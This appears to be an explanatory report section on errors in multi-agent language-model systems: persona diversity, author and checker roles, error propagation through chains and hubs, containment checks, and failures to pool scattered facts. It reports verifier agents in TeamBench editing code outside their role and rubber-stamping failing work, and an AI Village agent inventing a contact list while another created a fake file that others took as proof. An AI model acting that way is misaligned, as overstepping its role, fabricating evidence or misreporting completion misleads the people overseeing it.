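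Personas helped mixed-model teams much more than single-model teams. Averaged over seven benchmarks, they raised the best voting accuracy from 71.5% to 76.9% for mixed-model teams, but only from 65.5% to 66.0% for single-model teams.

The groups being compared also differ in more than variety, because only one has personas. When two copies of GPT-5 mini voted on four-option logic questions, they scored 0% without personas and 35.7% with them. Guessing would score 25%, so the default prompt probably kept the model from giving usable answers. Fixing the prompt would raise accuracy without making errors more independent.

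Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, separated the effect of giving agents personas from the effect of giving them different personas. Using 23 open-weight models, they ran three-agent debates with no personas, with nearly identical personas, and with increasingly varied personas. They measured variety by how differently the model represented the personas. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a debate without personas.

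| Test | Nearly identical personas | Most varied personas |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| Academic knowledge | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| Common sense | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Personas of any kind lowered accuracy, and making them more varied recovered only part of the loss. More varied personas did not make the agents' first answers disagree more often, so there is no sign that they led the agents to make different mistakes. Accuracy fell less for more capable models.

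Several differences could explain why Yang and colleagues found a benefit. Their personas suited the tasks, whereas Ferreira and colleagues used eccentric ones, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. Without personas, their eight-agent debates also scored 15 points below a vote. In the later experiment, debate without personas already matched a vote among nine samples on the same kind of maths problem (91.2% and 91.0%), so personas had less to correct. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

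The effect of a role also depends on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and scores for coding, but raised scores for writing and extracting information from text. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompting style did little to make programs fail differently.

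The same limits appear with a newer model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) gave three GPT-5.5 agents the same evidence and the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert, then had them judge whether a document supported a claim. Across six datasets, the advocate's errors correlated with the expert's at 0.86, while the sceptic's errors correlated with the advocate's at 0.52 and the expert's at 0.65. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the three agents were equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Some of the correlation may come from the agents reading one another's arguments between rounds.

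The correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors was only 0.29 on a set of Wikipedia claims, but 0.98 on claims made by joining four statements together. The panel accepted only about 4% of the joined claims that the evidence supported, so the advocate was hardly more lenient than the sceptic.

Ji then tried seven rewritten sets of persona prompts on 120 new items. The best set corrected seven items, all of which the panel had previously declined to answer. But the panel got 49 items wrong under the original prompts and every rewrite, and in 40 of those it rejected a claim that the evidence supported.

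### Authors and checkers

Separating the author from the checker changes the task, which can expose errors the author missed if checking is easier than producing. Finding the factors of a large number may take hours, but anyone can multiply them to check the result. This works even when the author and checker are copies of one model, because multiplication doesn't repeat the reasoning that found the factors. A reviewer that only reads an argument and decides whether it seems right doesn't have this advantage.

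Models also tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. Early measurements were hard to interpret, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, because a model that writes better answers than its rivals is right to prefer them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

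average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

A positive result means that a model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The average difference was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Every model's average was positive, from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

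Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. The preference therefore seems to come from something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of reasoning the model favors. A fresh session, which made models less lenient in Khullar and colleagues' tests, would not remove it. Ansari and colleagues had not finished a review by physicians, so their results don't show whether the model that wrote an answer ranked it more accurately than the other judges did.

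Tasks with known answers give more direct evidence that a model misses its own faults. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well 21 models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong solutions from other families. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly ones it tends to judge correct. For recent reasoning models such as Qwen3, checking their own solutions brought almost no gain, checking those of models in the same family brought a little more, and checking those from other families brought the most.

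### Different procedures and permissions

A role can give an agent a method it wouldn't otherwise use. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) split one model into four roles to decide whether a statement follows from a clinical text. A planner chose one of four types of reasoning, a solver applied the procedure for that type, a verifier checked the facts and the procedure, and a refiner made corrections. If the claim was causal, for example, the solver had to look for a comparison group before accepting that a treatment had worked.

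Accuracy rose by up to 42 percentage points over general prompts, apparently because the models' errors often came from applying the wrong rule rather than from lacking the relevant facts. But the test had only 80 items, and the procedures were written for the four types of reasoning it contained. A single agent with the same procedures might have done as well. Most of the remaining failures began when the planner chose the wrong type of reasoning, which gave every later role the wrong procedure.

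An agent may not stay in its role if only a prompt defines it. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) gave software and data tasks to teams with a planner that read the full requirements, an executor that edited the files and a verifier that approved or rejected the result. In some runs, only prompts defined the roles. In others, each agent worked in its own container, with access only to the files and tools for its role. The two setups had similar success rates, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times with prompts alone and 72 times with enforced permissions. When a verifier rewrites the code, no other agent checks its changes.

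Permissions did not make the verifiers good at checking. In a separate set of runs with enforced roles, compact models from three companies approved 49.4% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. Some approved work without looking at the executor's evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the task was finished. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

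*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed other TeamBench runs, covering six models and 28 tasks, and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points. The value of a verifier therefore seems to depend on the model, the tasks and the scoring. After correcting for runs that failed only because nobody had signed off the work, the full team passed 36.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for a single agent with all the information, a difference that could be due to chance. These studies measured success, so they can't show whether functional roles made the agents' errors less correlated.

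### Giving each role only what it needs

In many systems, an orchestrating agent writes the other agents' instructions. If it copies everything into every prompt, the agents no longer have separate functional roles, only different personas with the same context. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can avoid this. Each of its 110 scenarios lists 2 to 6 roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the orchestrator but is useless to the other agents.

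The model has to give each role the information it needs. In one version of the task, it lists the pieces of information for each role, and in the other, it writes the prompts. A program checks the result, and a scenario passes only if every role has everything it needs and nothing else. For example, if a coder needs the project background and the coding rules, omitting the background or adding the reviewer's checklist fails the whole scenario.

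The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by two GPT-5.6 models with 42.7% and 35.7%. When listing pieces, models made 2.2 unnecessary assignments per scenario on average. They also left out shared background that a role needed, especially for reviewers, who didn't receive it 17% to 45% of the time, depending on how the roles were arranged.

The strict scoring makes the models look worse than their individual choices were. In the listing task, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied 95% of the information that roles needed, and 94% of what it supplied was needed, but it passed only 18% of scenarios. The answer key also reflects the judgement of the five researchers who wrote it. Sun and colleagues scored only the instructions and didn't run the agents, so they couldn't measure how much harm each mistake would cause. An extra line of background may do no harm,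 but a coder that receives the private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

### A code author, a test writer and a reviewer

The circle mistake from Ron and colleagues' experiment shows how functional roles can help. The author has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but calculates the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

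Suppose first that the three agents are personas sharing one context. The test writer is prompted to be ruthless, but it reads the author's code and uses the same formula to work out the expected results, so the program passes. The reviewer, prompted to act as a senior engineer, reads the code, the author's explanation and the passing tests, and approves. All three agents have endorsed the program, but none has checked the formula. Adding more specialist personas may not help, since the reviewers in Ganesh and colleagues' study grew more confident in code that was still flawed.

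Now suppose each agent has its own inputs, tools and authority.

| | Code author | Test writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Specification and public examples | Specification, but not the code | Specification, code and test results, but not the author's explanation |
| Tools | Edits and runs the code | Writes private tests and runs a search program | Runs the code on new inputs |
| Authority | Submits the program | Decides the expected results | Rejects the program but cannot edit it |

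For each test, the test writer searches a grid of possible centres for one that is within the allowed radius of all three points. In the earlier example, with the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) and a radius of 6, the centre (5, 0) is at distances of 5, 5 and 1, so the points fit, but the author's program reports that they don't. The test exposes the mistake even if the test writer would have used the same wrong formula, because the test writer had to find a centre, not derive a radius.

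The test writer should test this condition directly, since random inputs to the full program rarely reveal the mistake. The reviewer can then look for requirements that no test covers and send back any input on which the program fails. An ordinary program should enforce the permissions, so the author can't read the private tests and the reviewer can't quietly repair the code.

The three agents still share a specification and possibly a model. If the test writer also requires the circle to pass through the points, it will search for the wrong kind of circle and confirm the author's answer. Running the test writer on a different model makes that less likely, but it won't help if the specification describes the wrong circle.

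## How does one agent's error spread through a network?

Agents with separate roles still build on one another's work. In the last example, the reviewer reads the test writer's results and may accept them even when they are wrong. How far an error spreads depends on how often agents accept the errors they receive and on which agents send work to which.

### A simple model

Suppose every agent in a chain receives one input and produces one output, each either right or wrong. An agent with a right input errs on its own with probability *e*. An agent with a wrong input accepts the error with probability *a* and otherwise corrects it. If one agent is wrong with probability *q*, the next is wrong with probability

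*a* · *q* + *e* · (1 − *q*)

The first agent is wrong with probability *e*. As the chain gets longer, the error rate of its last agent approaches

*e* / (1 − *a* + *e*)

The table shows the last agent's error rate if each agent errs on its own 5% of the time.

| Incoming errors accepted | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
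| 60% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 9.3% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 100% |

A long chain therefore need not fail if its agents correct a fair share of the errors they receive. If each agent accepts 60% of the errors it receives, an error by the first of five agents reaches the end only 13% of the time, because four agents in a row must accept it. Such errors account for 0.6 points of the fifth agent's 10.6% error rate, while its own mistakes account for 4.5 points. If agents accept 90% of errors, those from the first agent account for 3.3 points.

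The model underestimates how often errors survive if some are harder to notice than others. Suppose each agent accepts obvious errors 30% of the time and subtle ones 90% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. The average acceptance rate is still 60%, but an error survives four handoffs 33% of the time instead of 13%. An error that has already passed one agent is more likely to be subtle, so the next agent is more likely to accept it too.

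### Hubs and merging branches

A hub is an agent that sends its output to many others. With the same probabilities (5% and 60%), each agent that reads the hub's output is wrong 7.75% of the time, like the second agent in a chain. But these errors tend to occur together. If ten agents read the hub's output, at least six are wrong in 3.2% of cases, compared with about 0.003% if the ten erred independently at the same rate.

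This calculation assumes that each of the ten decides separately whether to accept the hub's error. Copies of one model may all accept it or all reject it. If they do, all ten accept it 3% of the time, compared with 0.03% if they decide separately.

Suppose a source agent answers a yes-or-no question and sends its answer to two analysts, who both report to a fourth agent. Each analyst is wrong 7.75% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases. But both are wrong in 2.0% of cases, and in 88% of those, both have accepted the source's error.

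The fourth agent receives two matching reports, which look like independent confirmation. If the analysts were independent, the odds that their shared answer is right would be 142 to 1, but because they share a source, the odds are 42 to 1. One report gives odds of 12 to 1, so the second adds some evidence, but much less than the fourth agent would assume if it didn't know about the common source. The overlap is also hard to notice, because each analyst may reword the answer and add its own reasons.

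### Unsupported claims in short chains

Measurements from real chains give a rough idea of how often agents accept errors. For *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. The agents wrote about ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written, then produced a new version. The researchers split every response into claims and scored each from 0 to 1 for how unsupported it was, using a list of reference facts and a language model's judgement.

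In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. The table shows what happened to individual claims at each handoff.

| Outcome | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Unsupported claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Unsupported claim preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Unsupported claim amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
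| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Agents accepted an unsupported claim, meaning they preserved or amplified it, in about a third of cases at the first handoff and a quarter at the second. If weakened claims also count as accepted, the rates are 52% and 44%. In the simple model, errors level off quickly at such rates.

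However, the responses' factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three agents, while a single model that could consult retrieved documents scored about 0.80 to 0.82. The scoring method may partly explain these results, because it treats a claim as unsupported if it isn't close enough to any fact on the reference list. An agent can therefore improve the score by deleting a true but unlisted detail.

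The published averages also imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and Llama always third, so the improvement could reflect a better final writer as well as correction along the chain. In a separate test, Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three models. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it wrote first, so reading the earlier drafts seems to have helped it.

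Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of another pipeline, with a planner, an executor and a critic, that corrected far less: later agents fixed only a small fraction of earlier errors. A flawed plan from the first agent was the strongest single predictor of failure. A plan may be harder to correct than a factual claim because the later agents work within it and may have no other description of a good plan to compare it with.

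### An error in one place or everywhere

An error that starts in one agent can do much less harm than an error in material that every agent reads. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They built six kinds of team from three Qwen models and gave them questions that require combining facts from several documents. They gave a false statement either to every agent that read the shared task material or to only one agent.

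Averaged over the six kinds of team, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared material. It fell by only about 2 to 4 points when the error started with one agent. The other agents then still had the correct material and could use it to reject what the misled agent told them.

More capable models were not necessarily more robust. Without errors, the largest model was the most accurate in every kind of team, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared material was false.

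The loss in accuracy also varied with the arrangement of the agents. The smallest loss mentioned for the oldest model was in a team that revised its work through rounds of feedback, whose accuracy fell from 34% to 28% when all its agents received the error. The accuracy of a mesh, in which agents exchange messages with many others, fell from 38% to 8%. This is weak evidence that meshes spread errors more, because the agents in both teams received the error directly. The teams also differed in their role prompts and in how often they called the model.

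Yu and colleagues then tried to predict a team's response to an error from the responses of its individual agents. Their method, called REPA, works in four steps:

1. Run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added.
2. Have another language model score, from 0 to 1, how much the content of each agent's input and output differs between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and relevance.
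3. For each agent, fit one matrix that relates changes in the messages it receives to changes in its whole input, and another that relates changes in its input to changes in its output.
4. Multiply these matrices along every path from the source of the error to the final output, and add up the results.

If each agent outputs only one score, the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose an error changes the first agent's output by 0.5. Two analysts read that output and each reproduces 0.6 of the change, so their outputs each change by 0.3. If a final agent reproduces 0.8 of each analyst's change, each path contributes 0.24 and the final output changes by 0.48, twice as much as it would with one analyst.

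On new questions, the rank correlation between REPA's predicted responses and the measured ones was 0.83 to 0.85, depending on the model. Predicting the final change directly from the original error, without using the structure of the team, gave 0.36 to 0.58. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of each response, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Its scores measure how much the content changes, not the probability that the final answer is wrong.

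### Estimating inherited risk

After a run, a system can also estimate how likely each agent is to have been wrong. The estimate can help decide which results to rerun or send to a person, though it does not stop an error from spreading. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this called IE-Prop in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

The method starts with a score *b* for the receiving agent, based on signs of uncertainty in its own output. It then examines the text of each exchange and learns two adjustments, δ₀ for the case where the sender was right and δ₁ for the case where it was wrong. If the sender's estimated risk of error is *r*, the receiver's score becomes

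*b* + (1 − *r*) · δ₀ + *r* · δ₁

With several senders, the method adds an adjustment for each. A logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), turns the total into a probability, which becomes *r* for the next agent.

Having two adjustments matters because rejecting another agent's answer can be a correction or a mistake. Suppose a receiver whose own score is −2 (a 12% risk of error) rejects the sender's answer, with δ₀ = 1 and δ₁ = −1. If the sender's risk of error was 80%, the receiver's estimated risk falls to 7%. If the sender's risk was 10%, the receiver's estimated risk rises to 23%.

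Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on teams of four small Qwen3 agents that answered maths, medical and general questions. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong final answer received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. Estimates that used the exchanges between agents scored about 0.05 higher on average than estimates based only on the final agent's text. In chains, the score rose from 0.631 to 0.655 when the estimate included risk carried forward from earlier agents as well as the sender's own uncertainty.

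These gains are modest, partly because agents also make new mistakes after receiving correct answers. An older method, which assumes that an upstream error can only increase risk, did better in some tests with the largest model.

Merging branches remain difficult for IE-Prop. In one of the three team designs, the final agent read the first agent's output and the outputs of two other agents that had also read the first agent's output. The formula adds an adjustment for each of these three senders but doesn't account for their overlap, although Ganguly and colleagues show that correlation among senders can make the formula's approximation less accurate.

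### Unreliable sources and shared records

An agent can accept fewer errors by comparing overlapping reports. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent did not know that any scout was unreliable, but it could find out because a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports about the same thing.

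As one scout lied more often, the routing accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while its newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Anthropic also calculated the results of two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the best achievable performance across several tasks.

The second policy works because the honest scouts observe the world separately. If two of them had instead copied the liar's report, the false claim would have had three supporters, and the policy might have excluded the remaining honest scout. Scepticism towards a source that disagrees with the rest is also risky, since that source may be the only one with the right information.

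Errors can spread through shared files even if no agent messages another about them. Reid and colleagues recount an incident from mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed.

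The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. The group included models from different companies, so mixing models did not prevent the spread. The file had become their common source, much like the false statement in the shared material that Yu and colleagues used.

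Agents can also pick up behaviour from shared channels. Reid and colleagues describe how agents that keep adapting to one another can drift towards an interpretation of a task that its owner never intended. There may then be no single false statement to correct, because each agent is acting consistently with what the others have done.

### Synchronised behaviour without a passed error

Agents can also fail together without passing on an error. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents separately chose the same way to get their jobs through, and the queue could not handle all of them at once. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million job requests, even though no agent had told the others anything false.

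Suppose a queue can handle 100 requests per second. Three agents that each send 30 cause no trouble, but a fourth overloads it for everyone. Neither testing one agent alone nor checking the messages between agents would reveal the problem. This failure also doesn't fit the simple propagation model, since each agent's choice is harmful only in combination with the others.

In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players gain by cooperating but may each be tempted to defect, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which reduced their total rewards. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on protocols, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A program that caps each agent's requests to a queue would not depend on their cooperation.

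### Organisations that share suppliers

The same problems can affect separate organisations. University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) announced a report with Zurich Insurance Group on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so that failures could spread across whole industries. The report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*, draws on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. According to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026), it distinguishes two risks:

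- Concentration risk comes from dependence on the same supplier. Two AI products from different companies may run on one underlying model or cloud service, and both stop working if it fails.
- Correlation risk comes from systems that respond in similar ways. Two products may have no supplier in common and both keep running, yet make the same bad decision because they learned from similar data.

A company that buys from several suppliers may reduce concentration risk but leave correlation risk almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so a second supplier's product may not expose the first one's mistakes.

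An insurer's average loss may be the same whether or not its customers' failures are independent. Suppose 100 insured firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, so the insurer expects one claim a year. If the failures are independent, ten or more claims in a year are almost impossible. If all the firms depend on one model that has a 1% chance of failing each year, there are usually no claims, but about once a century all 100 firms claim together.

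The interviews identify ways failures could coincide but do not measure how often this happens or how much it costs. Most interviewees worked for the insurer that co-published the report.

An organisation has less control over how an error spreads when it doesn't run all the agents involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations follow common rules, and systems with no shared authority. In the first case, the organisation can change any agent's model, require a particular message format or stop the whole system. In the other two, it can only control its own agents and check what they receive from others. A company may move out of the first case without noticing, for example when a customer uses a personal agent to interact with a service the company designed for people.

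Reid and colleagues treat a shared base model as a risk factor, whether the agents belong to one organisation or to several. A buyer's agent that runs on the same model as the seller's agent may fail to notice a mistake in the seller's offer, and the companies may not know that their agents share a model. Mapping these dependencies requires suppliers to disclose which models and services they use.

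### Containing errors

The simplest check on a handoff between agents is a fixed message format. In the travel example from Reid and colleagues, an empty field for the departure airport would have made the booking agent stop and ask. A program can also reject impossible values, and a separate model can look for implausible ones. Reid and colleagues also recommend comparing the final output with the user's original task, because the whole can be wrong even when each agent does its own part correctly.

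Suppose a check catches and corrects half of an agent's wrong outputs. The table shows the final error rate of a chain of five agents that each make an error of their own 5% of the time.

| Checks | 60% of incoming errors accepted | 90% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 18.5% |
| After the last agent only | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| After every agent | 3.4% | 4.3% |

Checking every handoff is most useful when agents accept nearly everything they receive. But the last row applies only if each check has an independent chance of catching an error. If all the checks miss the same half of errors, five checks do no better than one at the end. The checks therefore need different methods, such as a format rule at one handoff and an executed test at another.

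It also helps to know where an error began, since the agent with the most damaged output may only have been passed bad input by an earlier agent. Yu and colleagues measured each agent's decline, subtracted the part attributable to earlier agents, and picked the agent with the largest remainder. When they disabled the first agent in a team, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most. In a related test, restoring the instructions of one selected agent raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. However, a plausible mistake would probably be harder to trace than a disabled agent, which is an unusually obvious fault.

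If every claim carries a record of the documents and agents it came from, an agent that merges two branches can see when both rely on the same source and count them as one piece of evidence. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the records also show every later output that used it. Reid and colleagues suggest marking shared files as generated or verified. In AI Village, such a label would have distinguished the agent's empty file from a real contact list. The system itself should write these records, since an agent that invents a fact can also invent a source for it.

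Limiting fan-out, the number of agents that use one agent's output, can make widespread errors less frequent. In the earlier example, ten agents relied on one hub, and at least six of them were wrong in 3.2% of cases. If five separate hubs each serve two agents, this falls to about 0.025%, even though each agent is wrong as often as before. This reduction depends on the hubs making independent errors, so five copies of one model with the same documents would help much less. Alternatively, a designer can keep one hub and check its output more strictly than other agents' output.

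A fallback is another way to finish the work when the main system fails, such as a simpler program, a different model or a human team. It protects against a supplier's failure only if it doesn't depend on the same supplier. Many fallbacks start when the main system stops responding, but a system whose agents make the same error keeps running and gives wrong answers. A fallback for this case needs a different trigger, such as a sudden rise in rejected claims or in disagreements with a sample of human decisions. Business Quarter reports that companies can prepare by testing whether critical processes continue when AI systems behave unexpectedly. Reid and colleagues also recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks, so that operators can restore agents to their state before the error.

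Developers of ordinary software often use staged releases, giving an update to a small share of users first. A company can do the same with a new model, prompt or shared document, so that a fault reaches a few agents before it reaches all of them. The trial must be long enough to reveal the fault. If an update causes a visible failure in 2% of cases, the trial needs about 150 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A small trial can also miss problems that appear only when many agents act at once, such as an overloaded queue. A customer can't stage an update that its supplier applies to everyone on the same day, unless the supplier lets customers stay on the old version for a while.

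## What coordination is lost when agents are isolated?

Isolating agents stops errors from spreading between them, but it also stops them from sharing facts, questions and corrections. How much a team loses depends on whether its members hold different evidence and whether their work has to fit together.

### When messages can add information

Suppose five agents receive the same question and the same documents. One may reason better than another, but none of them knows anything that the others can't read for themselves. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, states this formally. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *S* the material that every agent receives, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the evidence that each agent receives privately. The condition

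I(*Y*; *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | *S*) = 0

means that someone who has read *S* would learn nothing more about the answer from all the private evidence combined. If it holds, no conversation between the agents can add information about the answer either. Every message depends only on *S*, the private evidence, earlier messages and chance, and processing evidence can't put information into it that was not there.

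The result applies to an ideal reader who extracts everything from the material. A real agent may overlook a clause on page 40 of a contract, and a message pointing it out can change the agent's answer, even though the clause was already in its context. Communication can therefore help agents use evidence they already have. Extra samples or longer reasoning can do the same, so a fair test gives isolated agents the same amount of computation as communicating ones.

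Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with independent voting, using Llama-3.1-8B on 250 multiple-choice questions. Five copies that debated for three rounds were right 56.7% of the time and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate samples was right 58.1% of the time and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy was within the margin of error, but the debate ended in a unanimous wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples. Replacing the agents' messages with messages about other questions lowered the debate's accuracy only to 55.0%, so the content of the messages seems to have mattered little.

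The same paper reanalyses 516 multi-agent configurations from nine earlier studies. On average, these configurations scored 4.2 percentage points lower than single-agent methods that used repeated samples or a matched budget. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these leads disappeared when the model's answer was chosen by a vote among several samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent systems, so the average doesn't show how often communication fails in general.

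### Scattered facts

Isolation does much more harm when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study this situation in people. In these tasks, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, while the facts that only one person knows favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks for agents.

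In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, which has hotels and supplies, that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
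- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two suggest that the truck is blocking the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. No agent can work this out alone, and none of them knows that the others have different facts.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while one agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Agents were right only 8% to 22% of the time before discussion, so keeping them isolated would have been even worse. However, the tasks are deliberately misleading. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and Li, Naito and Shirado kept them only if GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial information. The results show that groups can fail badly at pooling facts, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

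Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models, with 400 trials per model. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time.

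People have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis of hidden-profile studies, which found that human groups talked much more about facts all members knew than about facts only one member knew. In three of the HiddenBench tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

A capable model is not necessarily good at pooling facts. Anthropic found that more capable models did better, but in HiddenBench neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that across eight models, capability did not predict how well agents cooperated, even when they gave up nothing by helping. A designer therefore has to test the team itself on cases where the facts are divided among the agents.

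### Failing to share or failing to use what others share

To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues changed how agents exchanged facts in 18 of the tasks.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
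| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could reach the right answer once they had the relevant facts, so the main problem was that they did not share them. In the two-round arrangement, each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and its remaining doubts. This worked even though the agents were not told that their information differed.

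Other remedies were less reliable. On a smaller set of tasks, telling one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Adding agents reduced the benefit of discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although each size was tested on only a few tasks.

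Agents may also hear a fact and still follow the majority. In a test by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five Llama agents all saw some criteria that favoured a decoy, but each saw only part of a set of six that favoured the right choice. One agent with all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time. A vote among the five isolated agents was right 7.7% of the time, and a vote among 30 samples was right only 1.0% of the time, since most individual votes were wrong. Debate reached 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

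In that debate, the agents disclosed all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. When the four other agents all named the decoy, an agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages came from unrelated cases instead. The debate gave the agents a chance to pool their facts, but it also pressured them to conform.

### What agents need to tell one another

Agents that exchange only their conclusions can lose information, even if every agent reports honestly and accurately. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking an order. One knows which of two equally common connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which connector arrived. Whichever connector each agent knows about, it can only report a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities, but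 they can settle the question by exchanging the connector types.

Agents need to share only their probabilities when each has separate evidence about the same thing. For example, if three agents each read a different sensor on a machine, and the sensors' errors are independent, the agents can combine their probabilities without seeing one another's raw readings.

Chu and Shen tested both situations. For the sensors, combining the agents' reported probabilities gave exactly the right result with both of their main models. In a task about whether a product met an order's requirements, combining the probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while sending the specifications to one agent gave all 60.

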